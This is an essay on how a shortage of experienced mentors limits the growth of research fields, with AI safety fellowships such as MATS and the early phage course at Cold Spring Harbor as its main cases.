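# Mentor scarcity as a limit on how fast a research field can grow

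## What it means for a field to absorb newcomers

Mentor scarcity is a shortage of experienced researchers who can train the people entering a research field. Newcomers learn much of the work from these researchers, so a field with too few of them may grow slowly even when money and applicants are plentiful. The idea has become prominent in discussions of AI safety, a small field of research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, but it has older roots in economics and the sociology of science.

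Suppose a field has ten people who can supervise beginners, each guiding three at a time, and a funder doubles the field's budget. Three hundred people apply. The new money pays for thirty more stipends, desks and computers, but the ten supervisors already have full weeks. They could take on six beginners each and see each one half as often. They could give up their own research, which is what the funder hoped to get more of. The funder could let the thirty newcomers work alone, look for supervisors in neighbouring fields, or hold the money back for some years until a few of the present beginners can supervise others. Each of these choices has drawbacks, and most of the dispute about mentor scarcity is about how serious they are.

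The absorptive capacity of a research field is the number of newcomers it can turn into competent contributors each year. In the example, it is at most thirty if beginners need a year of supervision, and fewer if some never learn to do good work. A mentor is an experienced researcher who guides a newcomer's judgement and choice of problems and methods over months or years, so a lecturer with two hundred students does not count. Mentors are the binding constraint if more of them would raise the field's output now, while more money or more applicants would not.

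The term "absorptive capacity" is best known from management research. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, used it for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. A firm can absorb knowledge in this way without adding staff, whereas a field's capacity, as used here, is the number of newcomers it can absorb per year. Part of their reasoning still applies to fields. They held that the ability to absorb knowledge depends largely on what people already know, and they cited an experiment in which students who had first learned the programming language Pascal picked up LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. If research skills behave in the same way, a physicist or software engineer who changes field will need less of a mentor's time than someone fresh from a first degree, and a field's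 capacity will depend partly on who applies.

### Penrose's limit on the growth of firms

The closest precursor to the argument about mentors is a theory about companies in the economist Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). While economists at the time mostly asked how large a firm could become before it lost efficiency, Penrose asked how fast it could grow. Langlois (2024), in *Edith Penrose*, traces her understanding of this question to the summer of 1954, which she spent at the Hercules Powder Company, a large American chemical maker, observing how its managers made decisions.

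Penrose argues that the people who plan a firm's expansion must know the firm, its equipment, its staff and one another's habits, which they can learn only by working there together. A firm therefore cannot hire outsiders who already have this knowledge. Its existing managers must teach the new ones, which takes time away from running the business or planning the next step. Mahoney (2009), in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, closely paraphrases her as saying that the firm needs its existing managers "even to greet, let alone to install and instruct, the new personnel". The number of existing managers therefore limits how many new ones the firm can absorb in a given period. A firm can hire faster than that, but Penrose expected its efficiency to suffer if it did. The limit rises over time because, once the recruits have learned the work, the managers who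 taught them have time to spare again and more people can teach the next intake.

The argument about research fields is the same, with mentors in place of managers. Only people with experience of the work can teach it, they have to interrupt the work to do so, and the size of this year's intake affects how many teachers there will be some years later. Fred Brooks's 1975 maxim that adding people to a late software project makes it later rests on the same observation. Economists have since expressed Penrose's limit as a convex adjustment cost, meaning that the cost of growing rises more than proportionally with the speed of growth.

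Penrose described the limit as "fundamental and inescapable", but other researchers' tests support a weaker claim. *Penrose's The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*, a review of the book and of the research that followed it, collects several of these tests. If the limit is real, a firm that grows fast in one period should slow down in the next, and Shen found that pattern in 1970 among 4,000 manufacturing plants in Massachusetts. The test closest to mentoring is Kor and Leblebici's study of 1995–1999 data from large American law firms, where partners supervise and train junior lawyers. Firms that gave each partner many juniors while spreading into many new specialities or cities did grow, but they earned significantly less per partner.

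Some firms have escaped the managerial limit on growth. American companies that expanded by franchise, letting outsiders run branches to a standard format, grew faster than companies that opened and ran their own outlets. Japanese companies that initially sent more of their own staff to new American ventures kept growing in later periods. Statistical work on whole industries is less consistent. Gander found signs of a managerial limit in American data for 1977–1980 but none for 1983–1986. This evidence suggests that the limit makes growth harder the faster a firm expands, and that firms can ease it by standardising the work or moving experienced people to where the growth is.

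Experienced outsiders should be easier to bring into a research field than into a firm, because much of what a good researcher knows is useful in several fields, whereas Penrose's managers need experience of one particular company. But a firm's directors can stop hiring when they see profits fall, and nobody has that control over a field. If forty research groups each take on one more trainee than they can teach, no single person sees the total, and the damage may appear only years later, as weak papers and people who leave.

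### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

Mentor scarcity matters largely because newcomers often cannot learn research from a manual. The best-known evidence for this comes from the British sociologist Harry Collins. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, when nobody else had got past about half that pressure. The laser was neither large nor very expensive, and a person who had built one of the simpler kind could build another in a few days. By the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed members of all seven, and later of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

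Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one, and they often had to go back with more questions after a first failure. All of their teachers had built a working laser. Twice, people told Collins of failed attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built one.

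This was difficult partly because the teachers did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A group that tried to follow this advice could not make the electrodes. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

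Teaching also burdened the teachers. The government laboratory that supplied most of the British groups became harder to approach as enquiries increased. One of the inventors told Collins that demand for lectures and conference appearances had stopped the development programme for a full year.

The study needs some care as evidence about mentors. Collins picked the case because it suited his thesis, and he admitted that it was probably untypical in that respect. Rivalry explains some of what he found, since the university groups competed with one another and a member of the Canadian laboratory told him that what one publishes is never enough to let anyone else build the device. Better written instructions might have helped more. But when an unusually full article appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, an American group that set out to follow it began by telephoning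 its authors.

These laboratories were passing on tacit knowledge, skill that its holder cannot fully write down and that people learn mostly by working together. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) later distinguished several reasons why a skill is not written down. An experimenter may be hiding a trick, or may not realise that the visitor needs to be told about a certain step. Some things are easy to point at but hard to describe. Others are habits that matter although neither person has noticed them, and a few are like a native speaker's grammar, which the speaker uses without knowing how.

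The sapphire case of the title shows that three weeks of shared work can be enough to pass on such a skill. Physicists in Moscow had measured how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses its energy, and for some twenty years they reported values that no Western laboratory could match. In 1998 a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow and a Moscow physicist spent a week in Glasgow, without success. The same physicist returned for another week in June 1999, and the measurement worked. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins adds that difficult procedures tend to become routine as scientists learn to state what they had been doing without realizing it, or build equipment that makes the skill unnecessary. A skill that only a mentor can teach now may therefore be explained in a handbook some years later.

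Both of these cases concern techniques, which can be tested directly by seeing, for example, whether the laser works. Research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, scope them and drop bad ones without guidance, cannot be tested as quickly. It can take a year of work to be sure that a question was badly chosen, so a beginner working alone gets few chances to learn from mistakes. In the meantime, a mentor who has made many such choices can offer judgement. Collins has said, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), that science is "more about learning a language or culture" than about following formulae. That may well be truer of taste than of laser-building, but his laboratory studies do not measure taste, so they do not show how long a person needs to acquire it.

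### Four capacities that people run together

When people complain that a field cannot absorb more people, they may mean that it cannot train them, employ them, manage them or judge their work.

The capacity to train depends on mentors and their time. The capacity to employ is the number of paid posts in which trained people can do the work, and a funder can raise it fairly directly. In the example of the ten supervisors, the larger budget raised the capacity to employ but not the capacity to train. Conversely, when a field trains more people than it has posts for, adding mentors only increases the number of people waiting for jobs.

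A research manager keeps projects, plans and careers on course without setting the scientific direction, so someone who has run teams in another industry may manage researchers well but be unable to mentor them. A group can be short of managers even when it has plenty of money and applicants. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which studies the inner workings of language models, was asking for managers rather than mentors when it wrote in April 2024 that its growth was "likely to be bottlenecked on management capacity". The remark appears in the online discussion of *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* as an example of what large laboratories look for.

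Judging work means telling good research from bad when deciding whom to hire, which proposals to fund and which results to believe. It takes far less time per person than mentoring but requires much the same experience. The demand for it rises with the number of applicants, even if the field admits none of them. If each of the three hundred applications in the example needed an hour of expert reading, the ten supervisors would each spend thirty hours reading before anyone started work.

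In a small field, the same few people tend to train, manage and evaluate newcomers, and they often found the organisations that employ them. Trying to fix one shortage can therefore worsen another. For example, when an experienced researcher who mentored five people leaves to start an institute, the field has more jobs for newcomers but can train fewer of them.

### AI safety and the four positions

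AI safety researchers work on training AI models to behave as their developers intend, understanding how the models work inside, and testing them for dangerous abilities. Others in the field work on law, policy and strategy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field grew from the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, about 600 of them technical. Some people enter through a doctorate or a job at an AI company, and some by lateral entry, after working as researchers or managers in another field. Others join a fellowship programme, which pairs newcomers with mentors on a research project for some weeks or months. The largest of these programmes, MATS, had about 446 alumni by the time its co-director Ryan Kidd appeared on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

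There are four main views on what limits the growth of this field. The first is that it has too few experienced researchers. MATS reached that conclusion after 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and it says hiring is highly selective because too few senior people can supervise juniors. The second, more hopeful view is that a small group can train a large field if it teaches intensively and its students soon teach others. The third is that research should be divided into documented tasks that people with short training can carry out and others can check, so that most newcomers need little mentoring. The fourth is that something else is scarce, such as posts, managers or organisations, and that more mentors would make little difference until that changes.

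Much of the disagreement is about facts. How many newcomers can one mentor train well, and how many years pass before those newcomers can mentor others? If each mentor can train many newcomers who become mentors within a few years, a small group can build a large field. How much of the work depends on tacit knowledge and research taste, and how much could a stranger learn from written instructions? If fifty more mentors appeared tomorrow, would the field produce more good research, or would their trainees wait for jobs? Can people from other fields, or AI systems, do part of what mentors now do? When a field takes in more newcomers than its mentors can teach, does its growth stop, does it continue at a rising cost, or do people find a way around the shortage, as the franchising companies did?

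## The view that experienced researchers set the limit in AI safety

The argument that a shortage of mentors limits the growth of AI safety rests on three premises. People learn research judgement mainly by doing research under someone who already has it. One experienced researcher can supervise only a few people well. And nearly everyone able to supervise comes from inside the field, because outsiders lack the judgement that newcomers need to learn. If all three are true, extra money and applicants do little to increase how many newcomers the field can absorb until some of today's juniors can supervise others.

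The argument depends on all of these premises. If a good course could teach research judgement, it would hardly matter how few people each mentor could take. If a mentor could guide thirty beginners, a few dozen mentors would be enough for a field of this size. If an experienced physicist could supervise AI safety projects after a few months of reading, funders could hire mentors from physics.

### Two rounds of interviews

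Most of the evidence for this view comes from two sets of interviews by the fellowship programme MATS. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, published in May 2024 by yams (a username), Jones and colleagues, draws on interviews with 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, strategists, funders and policy experts. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. The paper keeps the interviewees anonymous and summarises their consensus, without reporting how many held each view.

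The project's authors kept hearing that a lack of research leadership was the main thing holding AI safety back, and they set out to check this. They found the claim "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mostly to medium-sized organisations that wanted more leaders, and even there skill with people often mattered more than original ideas. Small organisations had usually formed around a founder's vision and had plenty to work on.

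The study divides the people the field needs into three types. Connectors link theory to experiment and open up new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. Experienced people often combine these strengths. In early 2024, the safety teams at large AI companies and organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted Iterators most, while organisations with ten to thirty staff put Amplifiers first. Hardly anyone wanted more Connectors, except people who already had a strong record.

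The three types differ in how much mentoring they need. According to yams and colleagues, someone with proven technical ability can become a useful Iterator fairly quickly, given a problem to solve and a supportive community. Amplifiers mostly learn their skills in ordinary management jobs, and organisations often hire them with little background in AI safety. Connectors take far longer, and develop by arguing with many established researchers, who have little time and often work in places closed to outsiders. Hiring Connectors from other fields is "nearly impossible", whereas an Iterator from another field may need six months or more of retraining. The case for mentor scarcity is therefore strongest for Connectors, the type that employers were least keen to hire.

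That lack of demand may be misleading. One reader of the study objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small organisations grew out of one Connector's ideas, so the field may need more Connectors to start new organisations even if no existing organisation would hire them.

In the discussion below the 2024 interview study, one of its authors recalled that many interviewees had asked for something like fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. In such a team, one or two people would choose the direction for fifty, with managers in between, which fits poorly with the idea that one researcher can guide only a few people. But the interviewees were describing what they wanted, and the study does not report that any of them had run such a team.

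MATS took a firmer view after the 23 interviews of late 2025. John Teichman of MATS conducted all of them and calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. His interviewees were mostly team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. They said that even an organisation with money to spare could assign each senior researcher only so many juniors before supervision got worse. Research taste was perhaps the most essential skill, and the hardest to cultivate.

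Teichman found a similar problem in policy work, though he based this on fewer interviews. Many technically strong candidates did not know which government agencies exist or how a legislature makes policy. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and interviewees thought people had to learn it through mentorships and internships in government. The AI safety field does not have to supply all of these mentors itself, because an experienced official can explain how a ministry works without knowing much about AI safety.

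Organisations still mainly wanted Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical ones expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI tools took over more of the routine experiments. If they are right, the field will need more Connectors, who are the hardest to train and learn through long contact with experts.

The two studies don't show that the shortage is getting worse, because they had different interviewers and different samples, and the later one covered policy as well as technical research. Both come from an organisation that provides mentoring, and both end with an appeal for donations. The interviewees could still be right. A research lead knows how many juniors she can supervise, and the 2024 study partly contradicted the claim that would have suited MATS best. But hiring managers are less able to judge what the whole field would produce if it had fifty more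 mentors.

Little independent evidence supports this view. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed the posts and documents on hiring that she could find from roughly the previous three years, and also concluded that senior researchers who could mentor juniors were scarce. She based that conclusion heavily on Teichman's study, and warned that her whole review drew on a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS. She also cited research by BlueDot, which runs courses for people entering the field and so has a similar interest in the answer.

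### How scarce supervision makes hiring selective

According to Teichman's interviewees, organisations short of supervisors hire people who can work alone from the start, because they could not support a recruit who turned out to need a lot of supervision. The people they hire are usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction. To find them, employers rely on having worked with the candidate themselves or on the word of a researcher whose judgement they know. Employers give little weight to ordinary academic references because, in one interviewee's words, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

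Newcomers need supervised practice to become independent, but the jobs that would provide it go to people who are already independent. Newcomers who give up never become mentors, so the shortage that kept them out persists. The field can train too few people even if every employer acts sensibly. When employers hire experienced researchers from one another, the number of mentors in the field stays the same.

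The interviews support only part of this account. Employers can report that scarce supervision makes them selective. But neither study followed the people they turned away, so it is an inference that this selectiveness leads to fewer mentors some years later. Some of those people may gain the experience they lacked through a doctorate or a job in industry, and then return.

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compared applicants to the summer 2026 programme who had a referee at an AI safety organisation with those who did not. Mentors listed 19.6 per cent of the first group as people they might accept, and 7.2 per cent of the second. Much of the gap probably reflects other differences, since people with such referees tend to have worked in the field already. Among applicants for experimental research who had reached the stage where mentors chose, the reference was a weak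 guide. Given one applicant whom mentors had listed and one whom they had not, choosing by reference would identify the listed one about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Employers filling permanent jobs may rely on references more heavily, as Teichman's interviewees said they did.

They have some reason to want first-hand knowledge of a candidate, because written applications are a poor guide to later work. In MATS (2026), information from applications accounted for between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a timed coding test predicted who got into the programme but not how highly mentors rated them there. The ratings are themselves rough. Fellows who scored well on one quality tended to score well on all of them, which suggests that mentors were recording a single overall impression.

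Fellowships help employers by letting an experienced researcher watch a newcomer work for several months, which may be as important as the teaching. According to yams and colleagues, most people need years to learn to contribute. The main phase of MATS then lasted ten weeks, so the programme found it more reliable to choose applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch. The evidence from former fellows is mixed. In a 2025 MATS survey, 32 said the programme had improved their research or technical skill, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that it had given them a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary, and MATS expects that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

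If a fellowship works largely by identifying people who are nearly ready, it saves employers time but adds fewer new researchers than one would expect from its headcount. It may not identify them reliably, either. Teichman's interviewees said three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

Employers suggested several remedies. Some wanted longer periods of assessment, and MATS already offers extensions of six to twelve months, which in recent cohorts it has granted to about 80 per cent of the fellows who applied. Others wanted four-week trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Employers also wanted every mentor to fill in a standard evaluation of a fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. The shorter trials and standard evaluations would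 save experienced people time in judging candidates but would not train anyone. Longer placements would give newcomers more supervised practice but would take up more of the mentors' time.

### What the fellowship programmes show

Fellowship programmes have grown fast, and they would probably have struggled to do so if willing mentors were very scarce. Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 people in its pilot fellowship. By the second half of 2026, more than 200 had taken part, working for four months on projects proposed by Anthropic researchers. Anthropic reports that over 65 per cent had published work from the fellowship and over 35 per cent had joined the company full-time.

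MATS has added mentors faster than fellows. Its winter 2023–24 programme had 20 mentors. Its *Summer 2025* page gives 57, and its *Summer 2026* page gives 100.

| MATS programme | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The last column does not mean that fellows now get nearly three times as much attention, because many projects in 2026 had a main mentor and one or more co-mentors who came to meetings when needed, so one fellow could count towards several mentors. According to provisional figures for winter 2024–25, when MATS counted co-mentors as one, at least half of the fellows shared a mentor with two or more others. The time involved is modest in any case. Fellows in 2026 could expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and two or three hours was not unusual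 at the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group. Some researchers have taken on far more people over the years, such as Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models and has worked with about 60 MATS fellows.

Many more researchers have offered to mentor for MATS than it could use. For the winter of 2024–25, it received 87 mentor applications, with hopes of taking about 223 fellows in total, but expected to have 80 places. For summer 2025, it received 115 applications and had 57 mentors.

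A defender of the mentor-scarcity view can reply that willing mentors may not be good ones. MATS asked twelve advisers to rate the people who applied to be mentors in winter 2024–25. It generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, and took some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. But it chose these cut-offs partly to arrive at 80 places for fellows. With money and space for 150, it could have accepted more of the mentors who scored between 5 and 7, and nobody has measured how much worse their fellows would have done. Mentors' average rating of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four successive cohorts. This is only weak evidence that quality held up as the programme expanded, because mentors may judge fellows against what they have come to expect.

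SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs newcomers with mentors for three-month projects, is much larger and sets a lower bar for mentors. It typically accepts mentors whose research experience matches that of a late doctoral student or a MATS fellow, so someone can finish one fellowship and mentor in another soon afterwards. SPAR has previously said that mentors typically gave two to ten hours a week to a whole group. Kairos, which runs SPAR, expected to accept well over 500 people in a single round (*Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety*, 2026). It also plans to hire research managers to support newer and less experienced mentors, which suggests that it does not expect them to manage as well alone.

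How scarce mentors are therefore depends on the kind of mentoring needed. The field has many people who can guide a beginner through a three-month project, but it may have few who can teach research taste.

This difference is also the best defence of the mentor-scarcity view against the objection that fellowship programmes have grown. A fellowship takes a few hours of a mentor's time each week for one season, and the mentor often gets a finished paper out of it. A junior employee may need supervision for years. The shortage could therefore appear after the fellowship, when people look for jobs. Żurek cites a projection that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice one estimate of the field's full-time workforce in 2025. Some of these fellows will be part-time, and some will complete more than one fellowship, but even half that number would be far more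 than the field's senior researchers could take on as junior staff in one year.

The programmes' figures on later careers are not enough to show whether this is happening. MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In what it calls a conservative count, Kairos identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after any of its programmes. The two figures are hard to compare because SPAR is part-time and many Kairos participants are students near the start of their careers. They also do not show how many of these people would have found such jobs anyway.

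The share of former fellows who now supervise others would be the most useful number for assessing the mentor-scarcity view. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 alumni that could help to estimate it, but even the share who remain in the field after one, two or three years was still an open question.

### Why low acceptance rates prove little

People often cite the fellowships' low acceptance rates as a sign that mentors are scarce. Żurek writes that many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. For summer 2026, MATS had about 2,200 applicants, made offers to about 120 of them, or roughly one in eighteen, and put another 63 on a waiting list. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 1,059 people reached the stage where mentors made their choices.

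An acceptance rate can fall without any change in the supply of mentors. SPAR received 6,000 applications in one round of 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos says that many of the additional applications were of lower quality, although the number of strong ones also rose, and that many applicants attributed their interest to recent AI news. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that completed applications rose from 878 for one programme to 2,210 three programmes later. One person can also apply to several fellowships, which lowers the acceptance rate at each without adding anyone to the field.

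A low acceptance rate also doesn't show what a programme would need in order to take more people. SPAR says its mentors often have more strong applicants than open places, which is consistent with a shortage of mentors. But in 2024–25, MATS had more would-be mentors than it needed and too few places for their fellows. According to Żurek, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even with thousands applying.

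Those places may be empty because suitable applicants are rare, or because hurried reviewers fail to recognise them. Mentors may also have time for another fellow, but only one who needs little help, which would be the selectiveness Teichman's interviewees described. A programme could learn more by giving a few spare places to people on its waiting list and comparing their work with that of its first choices. If they did nearly as well with the usual amount of supervision, the programme had been turning away people its mentors could have trained.

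Newcomers named other obstacles. MATS reported that after the winter programme of 2023–24, 38 per cent of fellows called mentorship its most valuable part, but fellows still saw their publication record and funding as the biggest obstacles to a career in AI safety. A thin publication record may partly reflect too little supervised research, but a lack of funding does not. Teichman also found an exception among employers, as some large, established organisations clearly had the capacity to grow but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring.

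## The view that a small group can train a large field: the phage course

Some of the best evidence that a few experienced people can train a large field comes from the early history of molecular biology, the study of life at the level of molecules such as DNA. One branch began around 1940 with two researchers who studied bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. In 1945 their group started a three-week summer course, and by 1969 molecular biology had roughly 2,500 researchers. The course helped, but it cannot have taught most of them, and most of its early students already knew how to do research.

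### Delbrück, Luria and the phage agreement

Phage research had almost died out by the mid-1930s, the physicist Max Delbrück recalled in his preface to Adams's *Bacteriophages* (1959). Delbrück had come from Germany and taught physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, where the Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary so that he could spend half his time on biology. At the end of 1940 he met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee working on phages in New York. Luria later remarked that probably nobody else was then looking at phages as a molecular biologist would, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993). The two began experimenting together in the summer of 1941 at the Biological Laboratory in Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island. Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St Louis, joined them in 1943. Delbrück had no biology students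 at Vanderbilt and recruited only one person there, so the group could hardly have grown in the usual way, by training doctoral students.

Phages were easy to learn on. Half an hour or so after one phage infects a bacterium, about 200 new phages come out. Researchers count phages by spreading a diluted sample over a layer of bacteria in a dish, where each phage destroys the bacteria around it and leaves a clear spot. A student could infect bacteria in the morning and have a count by the next day.

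At first, however, those numbers were of little use outside the laboratory that produced them, because most researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves. If two laboratories disagreed, they could not tell whether their phages differed or one of them had made a mistake. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what the group called the phage treaty, an agreement to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993), researchers had found it almost impossible to build up comparable knowledge before the treaty.

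The agreement made results comparable because everyone used the same phages, and this probably shortened teaching too. A student who measured how long T1 takes to burst a bacterium could compare the result with a published one and find an error without an expert present. Teachers could prepare one set of stocks and exercises for everybody. Tools made in one laboratory also worked in the others. In 1945, for example, a researcher at Cold Spring Harbor bred a bacterium that resisted every phage in the set except T6, so anyone with a doubtful sample could quickly check whether it was T6.

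Standard materials also narrowed what people studied. All seven phages burst the bacteria they infect, but some other phages can stay inside dividing bacteria for many generations. Adams wrote that researchers had largely ignored this behavior because the bursting was so striking, and that its rediscovery sent the field in new directions. The neglect began long before the 1944 treaty, but the treaty gave people little reason to look. André Lwoff began studying the behavior in about 1949 at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. He had met the phage group in 1946, but his interests then lay elsewhere.

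### Three weeks at Cold Spring Harbor

Delbrück taught the first phage course to six students, with two assistants, from 23 July to 11 August 1945. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945) explained that very few investigators knew the techniques well, and that it wanted to teach the new methods and interest people in using them. Applicants took an admission test on elementary calculus, exponential functions, and multiplying and dividing large numbers. The students alternated nine half-days of laboratory work with nine half-days of evaluating and discussing their results.

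In the first session, students prepared a stock of phage, counted it and isolated a new phage from faeces. Later they selected bacteria that resisted particular phages and used them to sort the phages into groups. They spent three sessions on the one-step growth experiment, first roughly, then precisely, and then with several phages to each bacterium. In this experiment, a student infects many bacteria at about the same time and counts the phages at intervals. The count stays level until the bacteria begin to burst, then climbs steeply. The length of the level period shows how long a phage takes to multiply, and the height of the climb shows how many phages an average bacterium releases. In the last session, students infected bacteria with two kinds of phage at once and saw one kind stop the other from multiplying. Delbrück was working on an unexpected exception to this effect that summer,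 so the course took beginners from counting phages to a current research problem in three weeks.

Twelve students took the course in 1946 and worked in pairs to save materials. The Long Island Biological Association (1946), which ran the laboratory, found the pairing very beneficial, because several students were highly qualified and the pairs taught each other. The standard of work rose, and Delbrück could add harder experiments.

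One of the twelve was Mark Adams, an associate professor of bacteriology at New York University. A year later he and Delbrück taught the course to a class of fifteen, listed by Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1947). Adams taught it without Delbrück in 1948 and continued to teach it most summers until he died in 1956. Vernon Bryson, another member of the 1946 class, was one of three teachers who started a course on bacterial genetics at Cold Spring Harbor in 1950. Adams and Bryson are good evidence that students can soon become teachers. However, both were established researchers when they took the course, and teaching a three-week course with set experiments is less demanding than guiding somebody's research for years.

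The phage course stayed small. Sixteen students filled it in 1950, according to the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1950). The course ran yearly 26 times and taught well over 400 people, or about sixteen a year. Cold Spring Harbor expanded its teaching by adding other courses. In the summer of 1969, about 100 students took one or more of them and 75 specialists came to lecture, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report 1969* (1969). That is three experts for every four students, a higher ratio than most AI safety fellowship programmes can offer. The courses relied on many experienced people but took only a little of each one's time.

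Adams also wrote the methods down in a 1950 review. Delbrück called it easily the paper that phage researchers cited most often, and joked that they invoked it almost as a ritual, relieved at not having to describe their procedures themselves. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, also credits published manuals with extending the courses' influence. The physicists in Collins's study could not build a laser from written sources alone, but a phage researcher who followed Adams's instructions had the same viruses and bacteria as Adams, and often a colleague who had taken the course.

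### What the numbers can and cannot show

The surviving figures cover different groups of people, so they don't reliably show how fast the field grew. The 1953 figure comes from Cobb (2013) and concerns a symposium on viruses at Cold Spring Harbor.

| Year | Number | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 8 | People at the first phage meeting |
| 1950 | About 35 | People at that year's phage meeting |
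| 1953 | 272 | Scientists at the virus symposium |
| 1958 | Perhaps 100 | People doing basic research on phages |
| 1969 | Slightly over 2,500 | Molecular biologists worldwide |

Attendance at the phage meetings doesn't measure the field's growth rate, because it depends on who happens to be nearby, and many molecular biologists never worked on phages. Attendance grew by 30 per cent a year between the first and last rows of the table, but by 14 per cent a year between 1950 and 1958. Delbrück called the 1950 meeting because several phage researchers were going to be in or near Cold Spring Harbor that August. The 1969 figure is an estimate by James Watson, who directed the laboratory by then, based on the roughly 800 people who had passed through it that summer.

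About 130 people took the phage course in its first ten years, and at least 30 of them, nearly a quarter, became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. That is an average of at least three a year, a remarkable number for a handful of teachers working three weeks each year. Delbrück thought the course had also taught many people in related fields to read the phage literature critically.

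Even so, phage research had only about 100 people thirteen years after the first course. AI safety had about six times as many technical researchers in 2025, so the phage group is a better example of how to start a field than of how to enlarge one of that size. The course directly accounted for less of the later growth of molecular biology. If all of its roughly 400 students had become molecular biologists and stayed in the field, they would have made up about a sixth of Watson's 2,500. The rest must have learned the work elsewhere, presumably mostly through a doctorate or a job in someone's laboratory. Some of their supervisors had taken the course, but no count shows how many.

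### Students who could already do research

Few of the early students were beginners in science. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1948) noted that 30 of the 47 people who had taken the course in its first four years were active researchers with doctorates, and that most of the others were graduate students. In 1950, half of the class had doctorates. Such students knew how to plan an experiment and when to distrust a result, but they lacked experience with phages. The course therefore served mainly to bring trained scientists in from other fields.

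The class of 1947 included Leo Szilard, already an eminent physicist, and Aaron Novick of the Argonne National Laboratory. They stayed on that summer and tried to cross two phages, but got no clear answer. By August 1950 they had designed the chemostat, a device that keeps bacteria growing in constant conditions indefinitely, and Novick was reporting mutation rates measured with it. Few people with only a first degree would have got so far in three years, however good their teacher.

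The course also attracted people who were probably interested in phages already, since they gave up three weeks of summer to study them. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir describes the course's "recruitment value", but states only that the course must at least have confirmed the interest of those who went on to work in the field. No comparison exists with similar scientists who didn't attend. If the memoir's minimum count of 30 is near the true number, the course turned at most about 30 of those 130 people into specialists, and possibly far fewer.

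Watson believed that three weeks could teach something like research taste as well as technique. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report 1968* (1968), he wrote that many distinguished investigators had taken the summer courses before their famous discoveries and had often learned there "what was important to do". He was well placed to know, but he was also raising money for the laboratory and thinking of the people who had succeeded.

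Several of those people had much longer contact with the group. Watson was Luria's doctoral student. Gunther Stent, a chemist, took the course in 1948 and moved that year to the California Institute of Technology, where Delbrück was now a professor. The National Academy of Sciences' *Return to Caltech* (1993) describes seminars there several times a week in 1949, at which Delbrück insisted that results fit logically into some hypothesis. Members of the group also spent long periods at the Pasteur Institute. Many course students stayed at Cold Spring Harbor after the three weeks to try a small project, and researchers came back summer after summer. If the leading figures acquired their taste from Delbrück and Luria, they had months or years to do so.

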